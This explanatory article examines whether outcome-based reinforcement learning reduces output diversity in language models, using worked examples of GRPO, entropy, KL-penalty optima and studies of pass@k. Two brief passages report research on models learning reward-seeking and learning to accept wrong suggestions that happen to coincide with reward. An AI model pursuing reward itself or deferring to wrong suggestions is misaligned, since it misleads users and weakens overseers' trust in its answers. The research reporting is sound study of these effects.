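# Does outcome-based reinforcement learning reduce stylistic diversity and open-ended judgment?

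## Outcome-based training and the ways of measuring diversity

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by rewarding the final result of an answer and not the steps that led to it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the reward as zero at every token (a word or piece of a word) until the last one, where the whole answer y to a prompt x receives a single score R(x, y). Often a program produces that score by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training models after their initial phase, the name dates from late 2024, and reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the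 computing that goes into leading models.

Most researchers agree that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes models better at mathematics and programming, but they disagree about its side effects. It may lead models to write in fewer styles and to judge less well on questions that have no right answer.

### From base model to verifiable rewards

Most companies keep their training data and intermediate models private, which makes it hard to tell what any one stage of training did. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data and intermediate models for every stage of the model family described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The smaller "Think" model, with 7 billion parameters, is a good one to study.

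Training began with about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text, on which the model was trained to predict the next token. A further 100 billion tokens followed, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a short phase on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book gives an example in which two models were asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave the president's name, then continued with stray facts and dated news items of the kind found on web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

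Post-training, which is all training after the base model, began for Olmo 3 Think with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. About 70% of the roughly 2.27 million examples came from mathematics, science and programming. The prompts came from many collections, but two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. For much of the code, the developers kept only answers that passed tests, so they were already selecting for correct results before reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek R1 also made RLVR famous, and a model that imitates its answers may well pick up whatever RLVR did to its prose.

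Preference tuning came next. It trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the scoring model and directly makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. People did not rank its 200,000 pairs, because the preferred answer always came from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model from the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. The contrast between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the preferred one. In a trial on a development version, training on the pairs raised the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 72.9, while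 further training to imitate the strong model's answers lowered it to 64.5.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on 104,869 prompts, in which the model wrote its own answers and a checker scored them. For mathematics, the checker returned 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For code it ran tests, and for instructions such as a word limit it checked each constraint. But 21,387 of the prompts, about a fifth, were general chat, for which another language model scored quality from 0 to 1, so the stage was less purely verifiable than its name suggests. Judging models can also score answers against written criteria, which is called a rubric reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as the special case in which a program can check every criterion.

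### One training step in numbers

The usual algorithm for this last stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the model attempts one mathematics problem eight times and the checker marks three attempts correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.375. GRPO compares each attempt with its group and calls the result the advantage:

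Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation is √(3 × 5) / 8, or about 0.484, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so even the tokens of a clumsy or mistaken step get a positive advantage if the attempt ends in the right number. The trainer then makes the tokens of the three correct attempts more likely and those of the five wrong ones less likely, but it limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability.

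If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated from recorded success rates on 215,608 problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous in this way. They also proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation sets the size of the update, so a group split four against four changes the model most. Olmo 3 discards unanimous groups and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +0.625 and −0.375 in the example. The division affects how strongly rare successes count. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 under the original formula and 0.875 under Olmo's.

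Suppose two of the three correct attempts used algebra and the third used a geometric drawing. All three have the same advantage, because the formula has no term for how unusual or well written a solution is.

One part of the original design, the KL penalty, does hold the model near its starting point. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. *DeepSeekMath* included a small KL penalty, but Olmo 3 has none, and *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations now drop it. Studies of RLVR therefore differ in how far they let the model drift, so two experiments that are both called RLVR may not be testing the same thing.

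### Counting correct answers and counting different ones

The simplest measure of success is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what fraction of all possible sets of k would contain no success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains the need for this formula: the obvious shortcut of plugging the measured pass@1 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives estimates that are too low on average. For the eight attempts above, pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 0.64 and pass@4 is 0.93.

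Pass@k has become a common proxy for diversity in reasoning because extra attempts help only if a model's attempts differ. Two models can both score 0.5 on pass@1 but differ widely on pass@8. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest still scores 0.5, while a model that solves every problem half of the time scores above 0.99. But pass@k reflects variety only where it leads to a correct answer, and eight correct proofs get the same score whether they use one method or eight.

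Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the possible next words. If a model gives each of four words a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits; if it gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Researchers often track entropy during training because it takes almost no extra computation. Entropy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Ettinger and colleagues found that, after DPO, their model had lower entropy but higher pass@k on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

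For prose, the main distinction is between lexical diversity, which is variation in wording, and semantic diversity, which is variation in meaning. These kinds of diversity can differ widely, as in two invented sets of replies to someone asking what to do on a free Saturday.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Go for a long walk in the hills. | Spend the day hiking. |
| Try hiking somewhere green. | Spend the day baking. |
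| Lace up your boots and follow a footpath. | Spend the day volunteering. |
| Countryside rambles are hard to beat. | Spend the day asleep. |

In Set A, 25 of the 26 words are different, compared with 7 of 16 in Set B, so A is more than twice as varied by the proportion of distinct words. But A contains one idea for Saturday, while B contains four.

The same gap appears in real models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from the Olmo 3 models. They measured lexical diversity by counting distinct runs of one to five tokens, corrected for length. For semantic diversity, they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and took the average distance between pairs. On short-story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80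 in the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They also used a logical measure, in which a classifier judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another, because two answers on the same subject can have similar embeddings and still disagree.

Average distance is hard to picture, and many studies prefer the Vendi score, proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022), which can be read as the effective number of different answers. The calculation starts from a table of similarities between every pair of answers, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated, and divides the table by the number of answers. The eigenvalues λᵢ of the result, roughly the weights of the separate directions in which the answers vary, add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

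Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Four identical answers score 1 and four unrelated ones score 4. Three identical answers and one unrelated one score about 1.75, because the unrelated answer adds variety but is only one of the four.

The choice of measure can change a finding. Two pairs of identical answers, with nothing in common between the pairs, have an average pairwise distance of 0.67. Four answers that are each 0.67 from the others have the same average, but their Vendi score is about 3.5, compared with 2.0 for the two pairs. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such measures on whether they respond to variety (how many groups of texts there are), balance (how evenly the texts fill the groups) and disparity (how unlike the groups are). Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three.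 The test sets held 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for 16 answers to one prompt, but a small difference in average distance deserves little weight on its own.

In nearly every study, measured diversity also depends on the sampling temperature and on what the embedding captures. Temperature flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities when it writes. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for all models to keep the comparison consistent, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Most embeddings capture topic and meaning more than style. A model could therefore lose variety in its sentence rhythm and tone, or fall into the habit of ending on a maxim, with little effect on a diversity score based on embeddings.

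### What a diversity score leaves out

These scores usually measure variation among one model's answers to one prompt, so they don't measure similarity between models or across prompts. Ten models could each repeat a single answer, different from the others', and their users as a group would still see ten answers. Alternatively, each model could give varied answers, but all ten could draw them from the same small set. A model could also use the same cadence in condolence letters and product descriptions, which repeated sampling of a single prompt would not detect.

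Measured diversity can also fall because quality improves. If the five wrong attempts in the mathematics example gave five different wrong numbers, training that removed them would sharply reduce measured diversity without removing any correct method. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure diversity twice, once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. A fall in the second figure counts as real narrowing. This method needs an answer key, so it can't be used for stories and advice, the cases that worry people most. For these, researchers rely on human readers or on judging models, which have their own biases.

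Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence on a hundred questions and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common summary score groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. Calibration is linked to diversity because researchers sometimes estimate confidence from how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. A model whose answers have become less diverse will repeat the same answer more often, whether or not it is right.

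Open-ended judgment is the ability to answer well when several answers are defensible and no answer key exists: whether to leave a secure job, which of two drafts is better, how to weigh a treatment's benefits against its burdens. A model can vary its answers without having this ability. If it recommended a different career at random each time, it would score high on diversity. A good answer might set out three serious options and explain what would decide between them, yet sixteen copies of it would get a low diversity score, close to 1 on the Vendi scale. Karouzos and colleagues make a related point about their own measures, which record the spread of answers but do not show which viewpoints are missing.

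### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate three claims. The most modest is that outcome-based training narrows a model's answers on the tasks it trains on. Researchers can test this directly by sampling answers to the same problems before and after training, comparing pass@k and entropy, and counting the distinct correct solutions that remain. They can also use theory to determine whether the reward favours narrowing or merely permits it, but not to predict how large the effect will be in a given model.

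A bolder claim is that the narrowing spreads to writing and advice that the training didn't cover, as in the public complaint that rewards for code have flattened the style of recent models. Testing this requires training a model on checkable tasks alone, then comparing its stories, essays and advice with those of the starting model. Released models are weaker evidence because their training combines every stage. Olmo 3 Think can't be used to test the claim because its rewards included judged chat and its SFT data included a reasoning model's answers. The related RL-Zero models are better evidence because they go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, some on mathematics alone or code alone. Training on checkable tasks does affect other tasks. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on checkable instructions, scores on a general chat benchmark fell as scores on the instruction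 test rose. But that benchmark measures quality by how often a judge model prefers the answers, so the result doesn't show whether the answers became less diverse.

The third claim is that the narrowing does harm. A diversity score alone cannot establish this, because the score falls whether a model loses bad answers or good ones. The evidence has to come from consequences, such as whether readers find the writing worse, whether people who consult the model end up with fewer ideas as a group, or whether someone asking for advice never hears of the option they would have chosen. Calibration tests are also relevant, because users have little reason to look for another answer when a model gives one with unwarranted confidence. Harm could even arise without any narrowing within a model if millions of people consult a few systems that happen to agree.

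## Why rewarding correct answers can narrow a model's output: the theory

A pass/fail reward gives every correct answer the same score. If a problem has two correct solutions, the expected reward is the same whether a model always gives the first, always gives the second or alternates between them. The reward therefore allows narrowing without favouring it. If training still pushes a model towards one solution, the cause must be how the update works, the starting model's tendencies, small differences between rewards, or chance.

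### Three answers to one problem

Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a problem. Answer A is correct and has a probability of 0.30, answer B is also correct and has a probability of 0.10, and answer C is wrong and has a probability of 0.60. A might be an algebraic proof and B a geometric one. The model holds a raw score, called a logit, for each answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Plain policy-gradient training, the method on which GRPO builds, changes the logit of each answer y in proportion to

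π(y) × (R(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and R(y) is its reward. The average reward here is 0.40. A step of size 1 therefore adds 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 to A's logit and 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 to B's, and takes 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 from C's. Both correct answers become more likely, but A gains more, and the ratio of A to B rises from 3.0 to about 3.4.

The term in brackets is the same for A and B, so the difference comes entirely from π(y). That factor is there because the model learns from its own attempts, in which A appears three times as often as B. B is missing from 43% of groups of eight attempts. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, simulate GRPO with a simplified update in which an answer missing from the group keeps its old logit. A's logit rises whenever A appears beside a wrong answer. B will sometimes gain more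 by chance, but A has the better odds in every group. The phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics", from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, fits this pattern.

The table continues the example with the same three answers. The third and fourth rows show the results of repeating the update in very small steps, and the last row shows the optimum under a KL penalty, which the next part explains.

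| Stage | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | A:B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.30 bits |
| After one step of size 1 | 38% | 11% | 50% | 3.4 | 1.38 bits |
| Small steps, until 90% correct | 80% | 10% | 10% | 8.0 | 0.92 bits |
| Small steps, until 99% correct | 95% | 4% | 1% | 24 | 0.32 bits |
| Optimum with a KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 73% | 24% | 3% | 3.0 | 0.97 bits |

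B's probability rises at first, while C still has plenty of probability to lose. By the time the model is 90% correct, B's probability is back where it started, and when the model is 99% correct, it is only 4%. Training has made a correct answer less likely, although no update lowered its logit.

This outcome depends on the update rule. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) also considers a natural-gradient update, which measures step size by how far the probabilities move and drops the factor π(y). Under that rule, A and B would both gain 0.60 in the first step, and their ratio would stay at 3.0 throughout training. Training a real network follows neither rule exactly, because answers share parameters and changing one also changes others. The three-answer example shows only that training can greatly reduce B's probability even when A and B receive the same reward.

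With a pass/fail reward, maximizing expected reward does not by itself favor narrow output. A model that splits its answers evenly between two correct answers, A and B, scores as well as one that always gives A. The narrowing comes from how training reaches a perfect score. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the objective itself, rather than to the usual explanations of poor exploration or weak regularization, but that claim is too strong for this kind of reward.

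### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie between solutions, because among all the ways of being correct it favours the one closest to the reference model. For the usual form of the penalty, with strength β, the best possible distribution has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where π₀ is the reference model and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.25, the formula multiplies the starting probability of each correct answer by e⁴, about 55, and leaves the wrong answer's as it was. After division by the total, A has 73%, B has 24% and C has 3%. A is still exactly three times as likely as B.

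*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model gives the prior probability of each text and the reward is the evidence. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference model.

Small differences in reward can have a large effect, especially when β is low. Suppose the checker deducts a tenth of a point for untidy formatting, so that A earns 1.0 and B earns 0.9. At β = 0.25, the ratio of A to B at the optimum becomes 3 × exp(0.1/0.25), or about 4.5. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the same deduction multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³, and B almost never appears. To become as likely as A at β = 0.25, B would need to earn about 0.27 points more than A.

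The penalty also preserves B less reliably than the formula suggests. *GIST* (2026) proves that any policy (here, a set of probabilities for the answers) falls short of the best achievable objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If a model moved all of B's 24% to A, it would lose about 0.07 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. With β = 0.001, it would lose about 0.0003. Keeping B is optimal in both cases, but sampling noise and the rich-get-richer effect can easily outweigh a gain of 0.0003.

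### Whether the objective is designed to collapse

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that narrowing follows from the objective itself. They consider the model that training would produce if it solved the problem perfectly, with unlimited computing power and no errors. In common settings, they conclude, that model would concentrate on one kind of solution.

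When good answers have slightly different rewards and the KL penalty is weak, the best-rewarded answer gets nearly all the probability, because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. An entropy bonus, a common alternative to the KL penalty, has the same weakness. In RLVR, correct answers normally all have the same reward, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the penalty's weight β. If the reference model makes one correct answer a thousand times rarer than another, the optimal policy does too. This holds for both directions of the KL divergence, so switching to the one that people often expect to preserve variety would not help.

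GX-Chen and colleagues checked the mathematics in small simulations. In one, a region of answers with a reward of 0.75 was much likelier than a region with a reward of 1.0. The formula predicted that the model would switch from the likelier region to the higher-reward one when β fell to about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. By that standard, a model that starts training with a thousand-to-one preference for one correct answer over another, and keeps it, has collapsed, even though training did not reduce its diversity. The equal-reward result suggests that training need not reduce diversity among correct answers, because perfect optimization would leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

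*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof is also sound. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, and the model can never become fully deterministic. But that probability could be one in 10⁴³, in which case no user would ever see the answer. The two papers differ on how rare an answer must be to count as lost.

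The optimum can only partly explain what training does. It is a target only when the penalty is used, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out, and many RLVR runs, including Olmo 3's, omit it. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers is equally good, so the formula doesn't determine which one the model learns. The lecture adds that a model learning from its own samples still tends towards solutions close to its starting point, but this is a weaker constraint than an exact ratio. Training also stops long before it reaches an optimum.

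GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually "1", which the starting model already favoured.

The paper presents the result as support for the theory, and it does show that equal rewards don't guarantee that the less likely answer survives. But the optimum keeps the original ratio of "1" to "2", so it can't explain the runs that settled on "2". Chance must have favored "2" early in those runs. The likelier answer was then sampled and rewarded more often, which made it likelier still, much as in the three-answer example. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how training proceeds than about the optimum.

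### The entropy law and its covariance explanation

Researchers who monitor training usually watch entropy, and the best-known claim about it is a simple curve. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a model's performance R to its entropy H with

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and training set. Performance rises as entropy falls, but each further drop in entropy brings a smaller gain, and at zero entropy performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. On this account, a model pays for accuracy with uncertainty and stops improving when it has none left to spend.

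The explanation for the falling entropy works one token at a time. Let Δz(v) be the change that an update makes to the logit of token v. For a small update, the change in entropy at that point in the text is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(v), Δz(v))

with the covariance taken over the model's own probabilities. If the update mostly raises tokens that were already likely, or lowers tokens that were already unlikely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If it raises unlikely tokens or lowers likely ones, entropy rises.

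Applied to whole answers, the formula explains why entropy in the table rises before it falls. The first update raises entropy from 1.30 to 1.38 bits because the most likely answer, C, is wrong and becomes less likely. The formula predicts a slightly larger rise, 0.12 bits, because it is an approximation and a step of size 1 is large for it. But the same update also widens A's lead over B. Once A is the most likely answer, further updates make it even more likely, and entropy falls. A model that is already fairly capable when training starts is in that position most of the time, because the tokens it assigns high probability tend to be good ones.

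Yu and colleagues tested the covariance formula on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from 11 training runs. The formula gave the right direction of change in 42 pairs, with a median error of about 13% in the size of the change.

Entropy can fall quickly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Average entropy per token started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon came close to zero. GRPO often reuses one batch of attempts for several updates, so the later updates rely on slightly outdated attempts. To test whether this caused the drop, Xu and colleagues also ran a version with a single update per batch. Entropy fell almost the same way, which rules out stale data as the main cause. When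 they estimated the effect of each token separately, the updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it, especially in the first 50 steps.

The estimate assumes that training can change each logit independently. This assumption is good enough to track entropy on the training problems, but the estimate can't predict effects on other prompts, because those have to come from parameters that different answers share.

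### Losing errors, wordings or solutions

A model's entropy can fall without the model losing any solutions, so the entropy law alone does not show that a low-entropy model has lost some. In the last row of the table, entropy falls from 1.30 bits at the starting point to 0.97 bits at the KL optimum because the model loses most of its wrong answers. The balance between A and B stays the same.

Yu and colleagues turn this into an exact accounting. When a program marks each answer as right or wrong, the total entropy splits into three parts:

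H(answer) = H(right or wrong) + p × H(answer, if right) + (1 − p) × H(answer, if wrong)

where p is the probability of a right answer. At the start of the example, uncertainty about success contributes 0.97 bits. The choice between A and B has an entropy of 0.81 bits, which counts for only 0.32 because the model is right 40% of the time. The wrong answers contribute nothing, because there is only one of them. At the KL optimum, uncertainty about success has shrunk to 0.18 bits, but the choice between A and B still has an entropy of 0.81 bits.

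In the third row of the table, where training without a penalty has reached 90% accuracy, total entropy is 0.92 bits, close to the optimum's 0.97, but the entropy of the choice between A and B has dropped to 0.50 bits. Total entropy alone barely distinguishes this model from the optimum.

Yu and colleagues group correct answers by strategy, excluding those that reach the right number through invalid reasoning. They then calculate an effective number of strategies as the exponential of the entropy across groups, much like the Vendi score. If A and B are different strategies, the model in the example starts with 1.75 effective strategies. When unpenalized training reaches 99% accuracy, it has 1.18 left, or 67% of the original number, compared with 100% at the KL optimum.

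They applied these measures to Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 problems with six variants of RLVR. The variants' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet it raised the smaller model's score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, from 48.6% to 61.0%. With another, Clip-Cov, the smaller model had one of the lowest final entropies but the highest MATH500 score of the six, and it kept 96% of its original strategies. Wrong attempts also had more entropy per token than right ones in all 12 trained models, and the difference was clear in 10 of them when comparing attempts at the same questions. Average entropy therefore falls as mistakes become rarer, even if nothing else changes.

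These results don't show that low entropy is harmless. GTPO also retained the fewest strategies at both model sizes (84% and 86%), and every trained model lost some, though one lost only 0.1%. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when allowed 64 attempts. The comparison covers only five or six training methods at each size, with one run of each, and relies on a model to judge which reasoning is valid. It is stronger evidence for the distinction between kinds of entropy than for any particular estimate of how many strategies are lost.

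Yu and colleagues define, but do not measure, the part of this framework that matters most for style. Two answers with the same strategy can differ in wording, order, tone and length. If a model keeps all its strategies but always presents each one in the same way, Yu and colleagues call the change "standardization" and do not count it as collapse. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a second phrasing of the same proof adds little. In an essay or a letter, phrasing is much of what readers value, so standardization could be the loss that people complain about, even though this framework treats it as harmless.

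### Prompts outside the training set

The formulas so far apply to one prompt at a time. If a model stored a separate list of logits for every prompt, training on algebra would not change how it writes condolence letters. The simulation by Soubki and colleagues uses such a list, so the logits of any prompt outside the current batch do not change. A real network produces all its answers from the same parameters, so training on one prompt can change the answers to another. The equal-reward result does not rule out such changes, because it compares answers to a prompt that the objective covers.

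Soubki and colleagues describe such side effects with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to explain how traits change in a population under natural selection. A trait can be anything measurable in a model's output, such as the use of numbered steps. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, let T be its average over all answers, and let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

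ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

The second term covers changes in the measurement of the trait itself. It is zero for any trait measured from the text alone, because a given text has the same wording whichever version of the model wrote it. Only a covariance remains, so a trait spreads if the answers that have it become more likely, whether or not the trait had anything to do with the reward.

Suppose answer A in the earlier example is written in numbered steps, while B and C are in continuous prose. One update raises the share of numbered answers from 30% to 38%, even though the checker scores only the result. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They compare it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who bred silver foxes only for tameness but found that they also developed floppy ears and curled tails.

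In their clearest experiment, they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included another person's suggested answer. When the suggestion was right at least half the time, the model learned to follow it, and by the end of training it accepted almost every wrong suggestion on a separate set of test questions. When the suggestion was right a quarter of the time or less, the model did not learn to follow it. The reward was accurate throughout, but it still reinforced following suggestions because doing so often coincided with a correct answer in training.

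In a second experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on word problems. Features initially associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, while accuracy kept improving afterward. If style behaves the same way, much of its change could occur early in training, but Soubki and colleagues did not identify what the features represented.

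Both experiments tested models on the kind of problem they had trained on. The Price equation applies to any set of prompts, including requests for poems, but only after someone has measured ω on those prompts before and after the update. Because the equation is an identity that holds for every possible change, its close fit to the data shows that the sampling was adequate, not that a habit learned from arithmetic will carry over to poetry. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a form of accounting rather than a forecast.

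Teun van der Weij and colleagues address the causes more directly in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They propose a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks could be one such pressure. It compares reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward, with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. Reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided the training is diverse enough.

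The same logic could apply to style. If a trick helps with only one type of coding problem, the other tasks in a varied training set won't reinforce it. A general habit, such as numbering steps or restating the conclusion, could accompany correct answers in mathematics, code and science, and training would then reinforce it in all three. Such a habit also seems more likely to appear on new tasks. But van der Weij and colleagues built their framework to find the sources of misaligned behaviour, and neither it nor the toy model can show which habits of prose go with correct answers. That would have to be measured for each habit. Training would not consistently favour or discourage a habit unrelated to success, though the habit could still become more or less common by chance.

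A stylistic trait can also become more common without narrowing a model's output. If the share of answers with numbered steps rises from 10% to 50%, the answers become more varied in format. A further rise to 90% would make them less varied. Predicting uniform prose would require showing that many stylistic traits move towards one extreme together, and do so on prompts with no checkable answer.

No current theory predicts how reinforcement learning on one kind of task will change a model's behavior on another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) write that the field lacks a principled understanding of how agents trained by reinforcement learning will behave in new environments. They studied the problem by testing more than 100 sequences of training tasks in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Whether rewarding a model for code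 affects how it writes a condolence letter also has to be tested by experiment, because it depends on how that model's parameters connect the two tasks.

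## Training runs on mathematics and code

Outcome-based training makes a model more likely to solve a mathematics problem on its first attempt, but it can also reduce the number of problems the model solves when it gets hundreds of attempts. The debate about this trade-off began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RLVR by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the models without RLVR overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and most later studies respond to its result.

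### One attempt against hundreds

Yue and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K's school word problems to the AIME competition. Most of the trained versions came from another team, which had applied GRPO directly to the base models and rewarded only correct answers, so any difference between the two versions comes from reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of university-level technical questions, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Tests on programming and on problems with diagrams showed the same pattern.

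Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it at several points. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved, for the training problems and for 821 similar problems it had not seen.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, unseen problems | pass@256, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
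| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by about 3 points. On the unseen problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.4. On the easier MATH500 problems, the trained model's pass@256 was 97.2% at step 150, above the base model's 96.2%, but it fell to 95.4% at step 450.

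On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model failed. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, but checked this on only two problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, raised its whole pass@k curve.

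When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the gap. They also added a KL penalty of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The paper does not explain this drop. In theory, a penalty this weak does little to preserve rare correct answers, but it should not make them rarer either.

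### Problems and solutions that disappear

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted the problems that models stopped or started solving after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 16,384 at some puzzles. Their main subject was ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained with reinforcement learning for unusually long, starting from a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1. The starting model and the second version of ProRL solved the same 2,388 problems. The starting model alone solved another 175, and ProRL alone solved another 48.

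Wu and colleagues describe these items as correct solutions, but they merge all solutions that reach the same answer, so in effect they are counting problems. The mathematics figures add up to exactly 1,547, the number of problems in the test sets. The method can therefore detect that a model no longer solves a problem, but not that it now solves the problem in only one way.

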